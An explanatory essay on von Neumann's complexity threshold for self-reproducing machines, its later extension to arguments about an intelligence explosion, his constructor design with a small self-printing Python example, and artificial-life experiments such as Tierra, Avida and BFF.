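# Von Neumann's complexity barrier and the threshold of unlimited self-improvement

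## What von Neumann claimed and how it was applied to intelligence

The complexity barrier is a supposed level of complexity below which a machine can build only things simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can build its equal or something more complex, and its successor can do the same. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) proposed the idea in lectures in the late 1940s as a remark about construction. Later writers applied a similar argument to intelligence, and asked whether a mind or program above some level of ability could go on improving its own design without limit. People often treat the two ideas as one, although evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

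### The puzzle of the Fifth Lecture

In December 1949 von Neumann gave five lectures at the University of Illinois on automata, a word he used for both computing machines and living things. The fifth contains his fullest statement of the idea. It was published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. In the lecture, von Neumann considers automata that normally build other automata out of elementary parts, and describes two contradictory statements about them that each seem obvious.

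Machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, an automaton A that makes an automaton B must contain a complete description of B, plus rules for carrying out the work, so A should always be the more complicated of the two. Yet organisms make other organisms like themselves, and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones. Von Neumann considered the possibility that a gene needs to carry only a few cues instead of a full description, because it acts inside another organism. He did not think this accounted for evolution, which began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings and still produced complicated ones.

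Von Neumann reconciled the two observations by concluding that each holds over a different range of complexity. Complication, he wrote, is "degenerative below a certain minimum level", so any automaton that one below this level makes is less complex than its maker. Above that level, an automaton can construct others as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

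Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's tasks can be, its "potentiality to do things", rather than how intricate the object is. But to say where the minimum lies, he counted elementary parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. A warehouse of ten million loose bolts has a great many parts and can do nothing. This is presumably why he added that the parts must be properly arranged, so having enough of them is at most a necessary condition.

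Von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts is "in the millions", but he said that he had no good estimate and that getting one would be laborious. The guess holds only for his particular set of parts, which had one or two dozen kinds with simple properties. No single number marks the barrier for all machines, because the number depends on what counts as a part. He acknowledged that this choice matters a great deal. If the parts are whole organisms, the problem disappears, because they already do everything that needed explaining. Starting from single atoms instead means getting stuck on questions of physics.

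The two halves of the claim also have very different support. Von Neumann argued for the upper half by describing in outline an automaton that copies itself and can also make other things. For the lower half, that everything under the line builds only simpler things, he had the example of machine tools and what he called "a very strong impression". He used the word "surmise" at this point in his written outline for the lecture, which Burks reprinted word for word. In the upper half, he claimed only that some automata above the line can build more complex ones if somebody sets them up correctly. Nothing in the lecture implies that all of them do.

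Von Neumann said that all of this would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly, and he thought the definition would have to wait for detailed work on examples. He did not find one. He compared the problem to energy and entropy, where physicists had to discuss simple systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts. In a manuscript of 1952–53 he listed five questions about automata, the last of which was whether construction can progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated ones and, on some suitable definition of "efficiency", from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He promised positive answers to the questions about construction and self-reproduction. On the last question, about evolution, he offered only a few remarks and noted that it needed a less ambiguous formulation. By then he had separated "more complicated" from "more efficient",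 a distinction that much of the later discussion does not make.

### Where the name comes from

The terms "critical size" and "minimum number of parts" appear in the Fifth Lecture, but "complexity barrier" does not. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall attributed that phrase to von Neumann in *Self-improving AI* (2007), a paper on whether a program could improve itself indefinitely. Hall wrote that von Neumann had been looking for machines that could transcend "what he called the 'complexity barrier'", and cited the 1966 book without a page number. In *Singularity, part 5*, a later Foresight Institute essay, he used the phrase again to introduce a passage from the Fifth Lecture, but the term in that passage is "critical size".

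Von Neumann had made the same point earlier in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), a lecture he gave at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. He said that complication is degenerative on its lower levels, and that beyond "a certain minimum level" it can become "self-supporting and even increasing". The phrase "complexity barrier" does not occur in that discussion or in the remarks on evolution in the manuscript of 1952–53. He may have used it somewhere else, but it looks like a later label. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of notes on his theory, instead uses "threshold of complexity", and the essay *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever* uses "Von Neumann Threshold".

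Even "critical size" may not be von Neumann's exact wording. The university recorded the Illinois lectures on tape, but the typescript was full of gaps and unintelligible passages, and the tape no longer exists. Burks reconstructed the text with the help of listeners' notes, and warned that much of what he printed as von Neumann's words is heavily edited. The 1948 lecture is a safer guide to von Neumann's phrasing because it was published in his lifetime. It is also more cautious. In it, von Neumann said that above the minimum level the degenerative tendency "ceases to be universal", but he did not mention an explosion.

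In von Neumann's account, a machine below the minimum complexity has only simpler descendants, so each generation is further from the threshold. Something else has to put the first machine above it, whether an engineer or what he called a "peculiar accident". His lectures do not describe a machine that starts below the threshold and breaks through, although the word "barrier" suggests this.

### From construction to intelligence

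According to *From Idea to Reality*, a historical chapter on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann studied copying because he wanted general principles for designing immensely complex machines that could work on pressing scientific and engineering problems, and he turned to biology for ideas. The first people to repeat his threshold argument applied it only to construction. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had taken part in the discussion after the 1948 lecture, restated it in 1952, in a text that the post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reproduces. McCulloch wrote that in all our experience with simple machines, a machine makes something that needs no greater specification than the machine itself needed, but that with sufficient complexity "this limitation disappears". His example was a machine that picks up parts and assembles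 another like itself. Alan Turing had already compared minds with an atomic pile below or above critical size, so the idea of a threshold for thinking also existed by then.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, made the argument about intelligence explicit. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

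The first step of Good's argument is fairly strong. If a machine is a better designer than the people who built it, it should be able to improve on their work, provided that a better design exists and the machine has the means to find it. For an "explosion" to follow, the improved machine must also be able to improve on itself again, and the difficulty of finding the next improvement must not grow faster than the designer's skill. Good's definition guarantees neither condition, because it only compares the machine with people.

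A year later, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Scientific American* (1966) that he expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people had programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He called this point a threshold and found it hard to say how close it was. A program might meet Minsky's condition while being stupid in most other respects, whereas Good's condition requires superiority to every human being.

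By the time Hall wrote, many researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of attempts had produced learning programs that improved for a while and then stopped. Hall asked whether these failures showed that no program could improve without limit, or only that the programs people had tried could not. His model was a well-known fact about computers that von Neumann had also discussed in his Second Lecture. An automaton below a certain finite level of complexity can never perform certain operations, whatever instructions it is given, but one at that level can, with suitable instructions, do anything that any automaton can do. Computer scientists call this property universality. Hall wondered whether learning has a corresponding level, "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit", and called that "universality" too.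 Universality in Hall's sense is a hypothesis about learning, and it does not follow from the older sense, since every ordinary computer is universal in that sense without improving itself.

Hall gave an argument from bias against the existence of such a level. A learner has to favour some hypotheses over others before it has seen any data. The stronger this bias, the faster it learns, but the narrower the range of things it can learn and the more likely it is to get stuck. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be limited. In favour of such a level, he cited Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of inductive inference, in which an ideal predictor finds any regularity that a string of symbols contains. No computer can run this predictor, but there appears to be no barrier to better and better approximations. Hall took this to rule out a theorem that all learning machines must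 stop at one fixed level. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a machine could find the better approximations for itself with a practical amount of computation.

Hall's other general argument comes from von Neumann. No engineered factory reproduces itself, but living cells do, and so does von Neumann's design. Both have a constructor general enough to build anything it receives a description of. Hall suggested that a mind could perhaps have a similar "concept constructor". The analogy is a good answer to anyone who argues from past failures alone, but it is weak as a positive argument because Hall does not say what in the mind would take the place of the description. He still concluded that universality is possible and that human science is an example of it. In the Foresight Institute essay, he also connected von Neumann's threshold with a possible point on the IQ scale that one must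 reach "to get into the game at all". The passage he quotes, on automata that synthesise automata, gives very little support for this reading.

### What changes in the move

Von Neumann's automaton and Good's machine differ mainly in where the description comes from. In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann told his audience not to worry about how a fixed automaton could produce others larger and more complex than itself. He explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that the product's extra complexity shows up in the instructions, which have to be larger still. Somebody has to supply these instructions. A workshop might receive drawings for a lathe bigger and more precise than any it owns, and build it. It has then made something better than its own equipment without inventing anything, because the improvement was already in the drawings. Good's machine has to produce the drawings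 itself. Von Neumann's argument covers the ability to follow a description, but not the separate ability to find a better description among the enormous number of worse ones.

A self-improving system also needs an evaluator, which construction alone does not require. An evaluator is whatever determines which version of a system counts as better, such as a test, a mathematical proof, a market, or natural selection. A workshop can check a lathe against its drawings, but the drawings don't show whether the new design was worth having. If the evaluator is poor, a system can keep changing itself forever without getting better at anything that matters.

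### Four separate claims

Talk of a threshold for self-improvement mixes up at least four claims:

1. Reproduction: a system can make another system like itself.
2. Improvement: a system can produce something more capable than itself.
3. Unbounded improvement: the line of successors eventually passes any fixed level of capability, at whatever speed.
4. Accelerating improvement: each further doubling of capability takes less time than the doubling before it.

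Reproduction alone does not produce improvement, because a perfect copy is no better than the original. Hall similarly argued that even if humans can build an artificial intellect equal to their own, and it can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either can improve without bound.

Nor does improvement imply unbounded improvement. Let the first machine score 1 on some test, and let each successor close half of the distance that remains between its maker's score and 2:

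1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, …

Every machine in this series is better than the one that made it, but none ever scores 2. An observer who knew only that each of the first few generations had beaten its parent could not tell this series from one that rises without bound.

Unbounded improvement, for its part, can be very slow. Suppose that capability rises by one unit a year:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, …

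This series eventually passes any level, so the improvement is unbounded. But measured in doublings it keeps slowing down, because going from 1 to 2 takes one year, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Even the series 1, 2, 4, 8, which most people would call explosive, doubles once a year and so does not accelerate on this definition. To accelerate, each doubling would have to take less time than the last, for example 12 months, then 6, then 3. If that halving continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical system can do that, so a pattern of this kind has to break somewhere. Acceleration over a handful of doublings is therefore weak evidence that the improvement has no ceiling.

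Von Neumann's term "explosive" does not fit neatly into this scheme. He used it to mean that each automaton produces others that are more complex and of higher potentialities than itself. This describes improvement in every generation, but it isn't a claim about acceleration because it doesn't mention time. Whether the improvement is unbounded depends on the measure. If every automaton has at least one more part than its maker, the number of parts will eventually exceed any given number. But ability can grow in ever smaller steps, so a test score can rise forever and still stay below a ceiling, as in the series that never reaches 2. The inference that is sound for parts therefore fails for capability, and the argument about intelligence needs a further reason to think that the gains do not dwindle.

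### Four questions for each case

One can tell which of the four claims a given system supports by asking what improves, what stays fixed while it improves, what comes from outside the system, and what the evaluator is.

Hall imagined a program with human-level intelligence that does not improve itself, running on computers that keep getting faster at their historical rate. After ten years, the same program on a machine of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast. It could read a book with full comprehension in one second and take a college course in ten minutes. Only its speed would have improved, though from a distance this would look like an intelligence explosion. The faster chips come from an outside industry, whose customers act as the evaluator when they decide which chips to buy. The program would contribute to its own progress only if it used some of the extra speed to design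 better chips or rewrite its own code.

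## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann supported his claim about machines above the threshold with a design, which he outlined in the Fifth Lecture and worked out in far more detail in the manuscript of 1952–53. The design shows how a machine can build another at least as complicated as itself, even though a builder would seem to need to be more complicated than what it builds. It also shows how much someone must supply before the machine can do this.

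### Three units and a description

Von Neumann imagined a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts floating in a large container. In June 1948 he described eight kinds of part to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study. Four handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when a signal reaches it, a unit that welds two parts together and a unit that cuts them apart. A machine made from these parts floats among them, catches the ones it needs and joins them. He left the question of fuel and energy for later.

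One way to copy an object is to examine it and list its parts, but von Neumann thought it easier to start from a description. His machines store descriptions on a chain of girders, where a girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. He wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X, and suggested that it should record the steps for building X rather than how the finished parts fit together. The design then needs three units:

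- A, the constructor, takes a chain φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any chain, uses it up and produces two copies of it.
- C, the control, starts B and then A, ties the new X to the remaining chain, and cuts the pair loose.

B can copy a chain easily because it can work along it one joint at a time. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have already been copied.

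So far nothing contradicts the idea that machines make only simpler things, as von Neumann himself pointed out. A produces X only when it has a complete description of X, and on any reasonable measure that description is as complex as X. Two copies of a chain are no more complex than one. The result comes from choosing A + B + C as the machine X. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The process starts with (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
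2. C starts B, which turns the chain into two, giving (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
3. C starts A, which follows one of the chains and uses it up, giving (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
4. C ties the remaining chain to the new machine and cuts them loose.

The new machine and its chain are exactly what the process started with. The old machine no longer has a description, so it cannot repeat the process. Burks noted that this is easy to fix by having B make three copies instead of two, so that the parent keeps one and both machines can continue. In the later manuscript the machine builds first and copies afterwards, but this does not affect the argument.

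Von Neumann argued that his definition of a self-reproducing machine was not circular. He had specified A and B exactly, and C in terms that work for any X, before he substituted A + B + C for X. Similarly, a photocopier can copy a page of instructions for its own use without any circularity. None of the three parts can already reproduce itself. A turns a description into an object, B turns one chain into two, and C only starts the others and makes and cuts connections.

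### An extra part and its mutations

The design has room for more than A, B and C. Let D be any other machine that A can build and that does not get in the way of the rest. If the chain describes A + B + C + D, one cycle gives

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has all the parts its parent started with, plus those of D. By von Neumann's crude measure, the number of parts, it is more complex than its parent. But this growth happens only once, and the parent's description already included D. Every later offspring is the same as its parent.

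Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change of one element anywhere in the system. What it does depends on where it falls:

| Place of the change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A, B or C itself | The machine fails to reproduce completely |
| D itself | The machine has an altered D, but its offspring have the original one |
| The description of A, B or C | The machine builds a defective, sterile offspring |
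| The description of D | The offspring has an altered part, D′, and passes it on |

Changes to A, B and C usually do so much damage because every step of the cycle depends on them. If C starts A or B at the wrong time, or fails to release the offspring, reproduction breaks down. A change to the body of D may do no harm, but the offspring won't have it. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, only changes to the description are inherited.

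Most random changes to the description are harmful too, unless D is large. If D takes up a twentieth of the description, only about one change in twenty falls in D, and many of those will make D worse. Von Neumann nevertheless made inheritable mutation part of his definition of self-reproduction, because he wanted to exclude growing crystals, which also repeat their own pattern.

A short computer program can show the same four outcomes. This one, in the language Python, prints an exact copy of itself:

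```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\narea = 3 * 4'
print(s % s)
area = 3 * 4
```

The text in quotation marks on the first line is the description. The second line carries out the reproduction, as A, B and C do. The third line corresponds to D and has no role in reproduction.

Suppose somebody changes the 4 on the third line to a 5. The program now calculates 15 instead of 12, but the copy it prints still has the 4. If they change the 4 inside the quotation marks instead, the program still calculates 12, but all its descendants calculate 15. Misspelling `print` on the second line stops the program from printing anything. Misspelling it inside the quotation marks lets the program print one offspring, which then fails.

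The self-printing program relies on Python and the computer for nearly everything, whereas von Neumann's machine has to build its own machinery. But the logic is the same, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that self-printing programs exist in every general-purpose programming language.

### Why the description has two uses

The second line of the program contains the expression `s % s`, which uses the description twice. Python treats the first `s` as a template for the three lines and copies the second into it as plain text at the place marked `%r`. Because the description includes this placeholder, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself.

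Without this second use, von Neumann's design would run into a problem of size. In the manuscript he replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states. Such a grid, in which every cell changes according to a rule about its own state and those of its neighbours, is called a cellular automaton. A machine in this world is a pattern of states. Suppose that the machine fits in a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high. Its description has to give the state of every cell, plus six numbers for the position and dimensions of the rectangle. With a comma between each two numbers and a full stop at the end, it occupies at least

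(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12

cells. A machine of 100 by 60 cells would need a description at least 12,012 cells long, which obviously does not fit among the machine's 6,000 cells. Making the machine bigger does not help, because the description grows with it.

In von Neumann's solution, the description covers only the machine, and B copies the description without interpreting it. B can copy a chain of any length because it works on a small part at a time, so the builder does not need to grow with the thing it builds. He called copying the decisive step that makes it possible to reproduce without losing size or organisation. The parent must follow the description to build a new machine, and must also copy it so that the offspring has a description and can reproduce.

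Living cells also use their descriptions in both ways. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to make proteins, and enzymes copy DNA for the next generation. Von Neumann published his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, contrasted the scheme with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's view that chromosomes are the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. Brenner thought Schrödinger was wrong, because the plan does not include the means of carrying it out.

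Whether a machine needs a separate description at all is less clear. In 1949 von Neumann treated a machine that copies by inspection as possible but more complicated. By the time of the manuscript he thought it would very probably fail. Inspecting a working machine means sending signals into it, and these may set off reactions that change the thing being copied, whereas a description stored as a chain stays still. He also suspected that complete self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) nevertheless counts self-examination as a second workable method, and suggests that strands of RNA may have reproduced this way before there were cells. If that is right, von Neumann's arrangement is sufficient for self-reproduction, but others might also work.

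### What von Neumann established

The five questions in the manuscript were as follows:

- Question A: can a single automaton, with enough memory, carry out every logical operation that finite means allow?
- Question B: can one automaton build another out of raw materials?
- Question C: can a single automaton build every other automaton?
- Question D: can an automaton build a copy of itself, and also build other things?
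- Question E: can such construction lead to more complicated automata, and to more efficient ones?

Alan Turing had already answered question A in the 1930s, and von Neumann answered yes to B, C and D. He meant to prove these answers in full for the 29-state grid, but he stopped work in about 1953, before he had finished the unit that reads and writes the description. Burks completed the design and corrected a number of errors, none of them fatal.

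The answer to question C needs a qualification, because a universal constructor is universal only for a particular class of machines. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), the finished constructor extends an arm across the grid and sets the cells it reaches to the required states. It can build any finite machine that is inactive until it receives a starting signal. But no machine can build certain other patterns, because they can exist only at the very beginning of the grid's history.

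Question E was harder because von Neumann had no definition of "efficiency". In his Fourth Lecture he had said that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying its environment. A computer that suits mathematical analysis may do badly at number theory. To answer the second half of question E, he would therefore have needed an environment and an evaluator, and the design contains neither.

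Von Neumann made two suggestions about evolution. One was to add devices that would alter the parts of the description for D, or for A, B and C, according to signals the machine had received during its life. Such a machine would rewrite its own design based on experience, but he said the idea would need much more analysis to become relevant. The other was natural selection. Machines on the grid cannot move freely, so as they multiply they eventually run into each other's space. He thought these conflicts might drive evolution under conditions that could be quite complicated. He did not work out either idea.

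Sayama and Nehaniv similarly separate the problem of how a mechanism can produce something at least as complex as itself from the problem of how complexity can then increase over several generations. In their view, von Neumann solved the first problem explicitly and the second only in principle. His own example has no source of random variation, because every cell on the grid follows a fixed rule.

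### A family of self-reproducers

Barry McMullin argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could give rise to more complex machines. On this reading, von Neumann's real result is a connected family of self-reproducing machines. His design is far more elaborate than it would need to be if he had only wanted a machine that copies itself, but McMullin argued that people who judge it by that goal have misunderstood the problem.

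The family comes from varying D. For every suitable machine D there is a self-reproducer

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

with the same A, B and C. Since D can be as large as one likes, the family has members more complex than any given level. Its members are also connected, because a mutation in the description of D turns one of them into another. So there are paths leading from simple members to complicated ones.

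The connections between self-reproducers matter at least as much as their range of sizes. If any change to a self-reproducer made it sterile, nothing could evolve, even in a world that contained self-reproducers of every size. In von Neumann's family, a half-finished D that does nothing useful still gets copied, as long as it doesn't interfere with A, B and C. If a useful device needs 1,000 parts, a line of descent can pass through 999 useless versions without dying out.

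That is a good argument that complexity can grow, but it gives no reason to expect that it will. A useless D takes time and material to copy, so competition would tend to favour machines that had lost it. Even if some lineages can become more complex, nearly all of them could stay the same or get simpler. To find out whether complexity grows in practice, people have had to run tests with populations of copying programs.

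On McMullin's reading, the automaton's basic machinery stays fixed, including A, B, C and the code that A uses to read descriptions. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, took von Neumann to have explained why organisms can evolve by modifying and extending their genetic instructions, without redesigning their basic biochemical machinery. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that the automaton's code is especially hard to change, since any new reading of a symbol affects every instruction in which the symbol occurs. This is very likely also why the genetic code hardly varies between organisms.

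This makes the automaton a rather poor model of recursive self-improvement. D can become more capable without any improvement in the ability to build. A can already build everything in its class, so a successor could not build a wider range of things. It could at most be faster, smaller or more reliable.

### Small patterns that copy themselves

The barrier is not only a matter of size, because very small things can reproduce. In an example from Burks, each cell of a grid is in state 0 or 1, and a cell changes to 1 whenever one of its neighbours is 1. A single cell in state 1 then "reproduces itself" in the cells around it. Under some other rules, every pattern copies itself. In one that Sayama and Nehaniv describe, each cell's next state is the remainder when the sum of its neighbours' states is divided by a prime number.

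In both examples the grid's rule, rather than the pattern itself, does the copying. This is von Neumann's problem of parts that are too capable. To exclude such cases, Burks proposed requiring a self-reproducing automaton to also be a Turing machine, a general model of a computer with a tape for memory.

Gabor Herman showed in 1973 that this does not work, because universal computation can be added quite easily to an almost trivial replicator. The resulting pattern can compute and copy itself, but the two abilities are unrelated. Sayama and Nehaniv make the same criticism of later designs, in which researchers added computing power to small replicators but it neither helped with reproduction nor led to inheritable variation.

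Christopher Langton's loop (1984) is a more serious challenge. It fits in a rectangle of about 150 cells, on a grid where each cell has eight possible states. Signals circulate inside a loop with a protective sheath. They make an arm grow out of the loop and turn corners until it closes into a second loop, and they are also copied into the new loop. Langton's loop therefore uses its signals the way von Neumann's machine uses its description, both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Langton proposed this double use as the test for non-trivial self-reproduction.

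McMullin replies that none of these patterns reproduces by means of a universal constructor, so they have little room to evolve. The signals in Langton's loop are instructions for building that loop. The loop has no place for a description of an arbitrary machine D, and no mechanism that could build D from one. Sayama and Nehaniv also conclude that the loop fails von Neumann's own test, because it has no capacity for inheritable mutation. Other researchers later removed part of the sheath and then all of it. Sayama and Nehaniv find it hard to say that the smallest resulting patterns really differ from the trivial replicators.

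The reply is convincing about Langton's loop, but inheritable mutation does not need a large machine either. In 1999 Sayama published the "evoloop", a variant of Langton's loop that mutates, passes on the changes and undergoes natural selection. It meets von Neumann's stated criterion without a universal constructor. But it lacks the range of von Neumann's family of automata, in which D can be anything that A can build. McMullin's defence of von Neumann therefore rests on how far a line of descent could go in principle, since small patterns can also copy themselves and inherit changes.

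### How large the working versions are

The universal constructor is much larger than a loop. According to *From Idea to Reality*, John Kemeny estimated in 1955 that von Neumann's machine and its description would need about 200,000 cells. Nobody could run it at the time. The first working version, which Umberto Pesavento published in 1995, made some simplifications and used a grid devised by Renato Nobili, with 32 states per cell instead of 29, so that signals could cross more easily. The machine has about 6,300 cells and its description about 145,000. By 2012 programmers had compressed the description so much that a complete self-reproducer on the same kind of grid needed fewer than 15,000 cells.

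Other grids give very different numbers. In 1968 Edgar Codd designed a self-reproducing machine for cells with only eight states. The corrected version that Tim Hutton built in 2010 had more than 45 million non-empty cells and a description of 208 million cells. That is over 1,500 times as many cells as in Pesavento's version. Part of the difference probably comes from the particular design, but simpler parts also tend to need longer descriptions, because the description has to specify things that more capable parts would do by themselves.

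Pesavento's total of about 150,000 cells is well below von Neumann's guess of millions of parts, and the compressed version's total is lower still, but the counts are not quite comparable. Von Neumann's guess was about floating girders, muscles and signal units, and a cell with 29 states is more complicated than any of these. Burks noted that each cell could be built from switches and delays. At only ten of these elements per cell, Pesavento's machine and description would contain about 1.5 million parts, so von Neumann's guess may have been reasonable for the kind of parts he had in mind.

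Each of these self-reproducing machines shows only that the minimum size for its grid is no larger than its own, because a smaller one might exist. Von Neumann wrote that he could not prove his constructions to be optimal in any sense.

### Size or organisation

On this evidence, the barrier depends mainly on how a machine is organised. Self-replicating patterns of one cell and of 150 cells are counterexamples to the literal claim that every machine below some number of parts makes only simpler things. Excluding replicators that lack a universal constructor would save the claim, but then the need for a constructor would explain the barrier, and the minimum number of parts would only be a consequence of that need. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* also interprets the threshold in terms of organisation, as the point at which a machine has a separate description that it can both follow and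 copy.

The number of parts matters little. Suppose a workshop can make all its own components except ball bearings. Its copy would have no bearings, so it would not run. Adding the ability to make bearings would fix this, even if it took only a few parts, but adding a thousand girders would not. The important property is that a constructor can build itself. A workshop that almost has this property still produces something worse than itself, which is presumably why von Neumann saw only decline in ordinary machine tools.

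Organisation requires parts, so for any given kinds of parts and physical laws there must be a smallest machine that can reproduce in von Neumann's way. Nobody has calculated how many of his floating parts such a machine would need.

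## Computer programs that copy themselves and mutate

Von Neumann's design shows that complexity can grow, but it lacks random variation and selection between machines. Systems built since then have both. In them, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computer memory and processor time. Researchers use these systems to test whether the programs become more complex and continue to do so.

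### Tierra

Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray, an ecologist, started each run with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, called the "ancestor". The ancestor calculates its own length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the older ones and those that have made many errors. Tierra also flips a random bit about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

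Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching for a short pattern instead of going to an exact address. Ray's programs have no separate description of themselves. Each program copies the same instructions it runs, so its offspring can inherit changes to the copying routine. In von Neumann's family of machines, the useful inherited changes are in part D.

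A single changed bit is enough to make a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a mutation turns 1100 into 1110, the program finds an end marker too early and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring get only the first 45, which don't include the copying routine, so they cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so the short programs can use the copying routine of a full-length program nearby. They multiply quickly because they have fewer instructions to copy.

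Ray also found 79-instruction programs that resisted these parasites, 51-instruction parasites that got round the resistance, and 80-instruction programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. He had designed none of this, and had written the ancestor only to debug the simulator, so competition between programs can clearly produce unplanned adaptations. The evidence that it increases complexity is weaker, since the first parasites had lost almost half their code.

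Whether Tierra's programs got shorter depended on how Ray shared out processor time. If every program gets the same amount, short ones have an advantage. In later runs of this kind, self-copying programs shrank to 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run, and then stopped shrinking. The 22-instruction program was simpler than its ancestor by von Neumann's crude measure, but it copied itself nearly six times as fast, in 146 steps instead of 839.

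When Ray gave longer programs extra time, their length usually rose to a plateau in the upper hundreds of instructions, though in one run it passed 23,000. When he tried to favour neither long nor short programs, they stayed at 80-odd instructions until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. The trend towards shorter programs was mostly a result of how he allotted time, so we can infer little from it about evolution in general.

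### Avida

Programs in Tierra compete only at getting copied. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments with a related system, Avida, in which programs could also earn processor time by performing any of nine logical functions. Each function multiplied a program's processor time by between 2 and 32. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, and a program must use it at least five times, coordinated with other instructions, to perform EQU. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

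Each population started from a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers studied most closely, it appeared at the 111th mutational step. Of the 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program with EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. A process that accepted only improvements could not have followed this route.

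The researchers then checked whether EQU depended on particular simpler functions. They removed the reward for one or two of the eight, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward, a difference that could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 settings, so no single function or pair of functions was essential.

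Rewards for intermediate steps do seem to matter. The researchers also ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and concluded that complex functions evolve from simpler ones provided selection also favours the simpler ones. This suggests that populations would rarely get through the 999 useless versions of D, even though von Neumann's design allows it.

The rewards are also limited. A program that performs all nine functions multiplies its processor time by 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and can then gain nothing more from logic. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, points out that the researchers built the drive towards complexity into Avida by providing nine progressively harder tasks. That was reasonable for studying how a complex feature can evolve, but it means that the evaluator came entirely from outside.

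### Replicators from random code

The ancestors in Tierra and Avida could already reproduce, so neither experiment shows how hard it is for reproduction to arise. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with random code instead. Its main system contains 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language called BFF. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, two of which copy a byte from one place to another. The computer repeatedly joins two programs end to end, runs the result and separates the halves. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners, so one may happen to turn its partner into a copy of itself, although the system does not reward this.

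Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Early takeovers were rare, occurring in only three of a separate set of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds each. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves, and that chance in the starting code or in mutation plays a smaller part.

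A follow-up from the same Google team casts doubt on this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that can detect a replicator before it spreads. They found about one random program in 29 million is a replicator. The interacting programs took about 5 million tries on average to produce one. But when the researchers simply generated random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions, it took 450,000 tries, and a small further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

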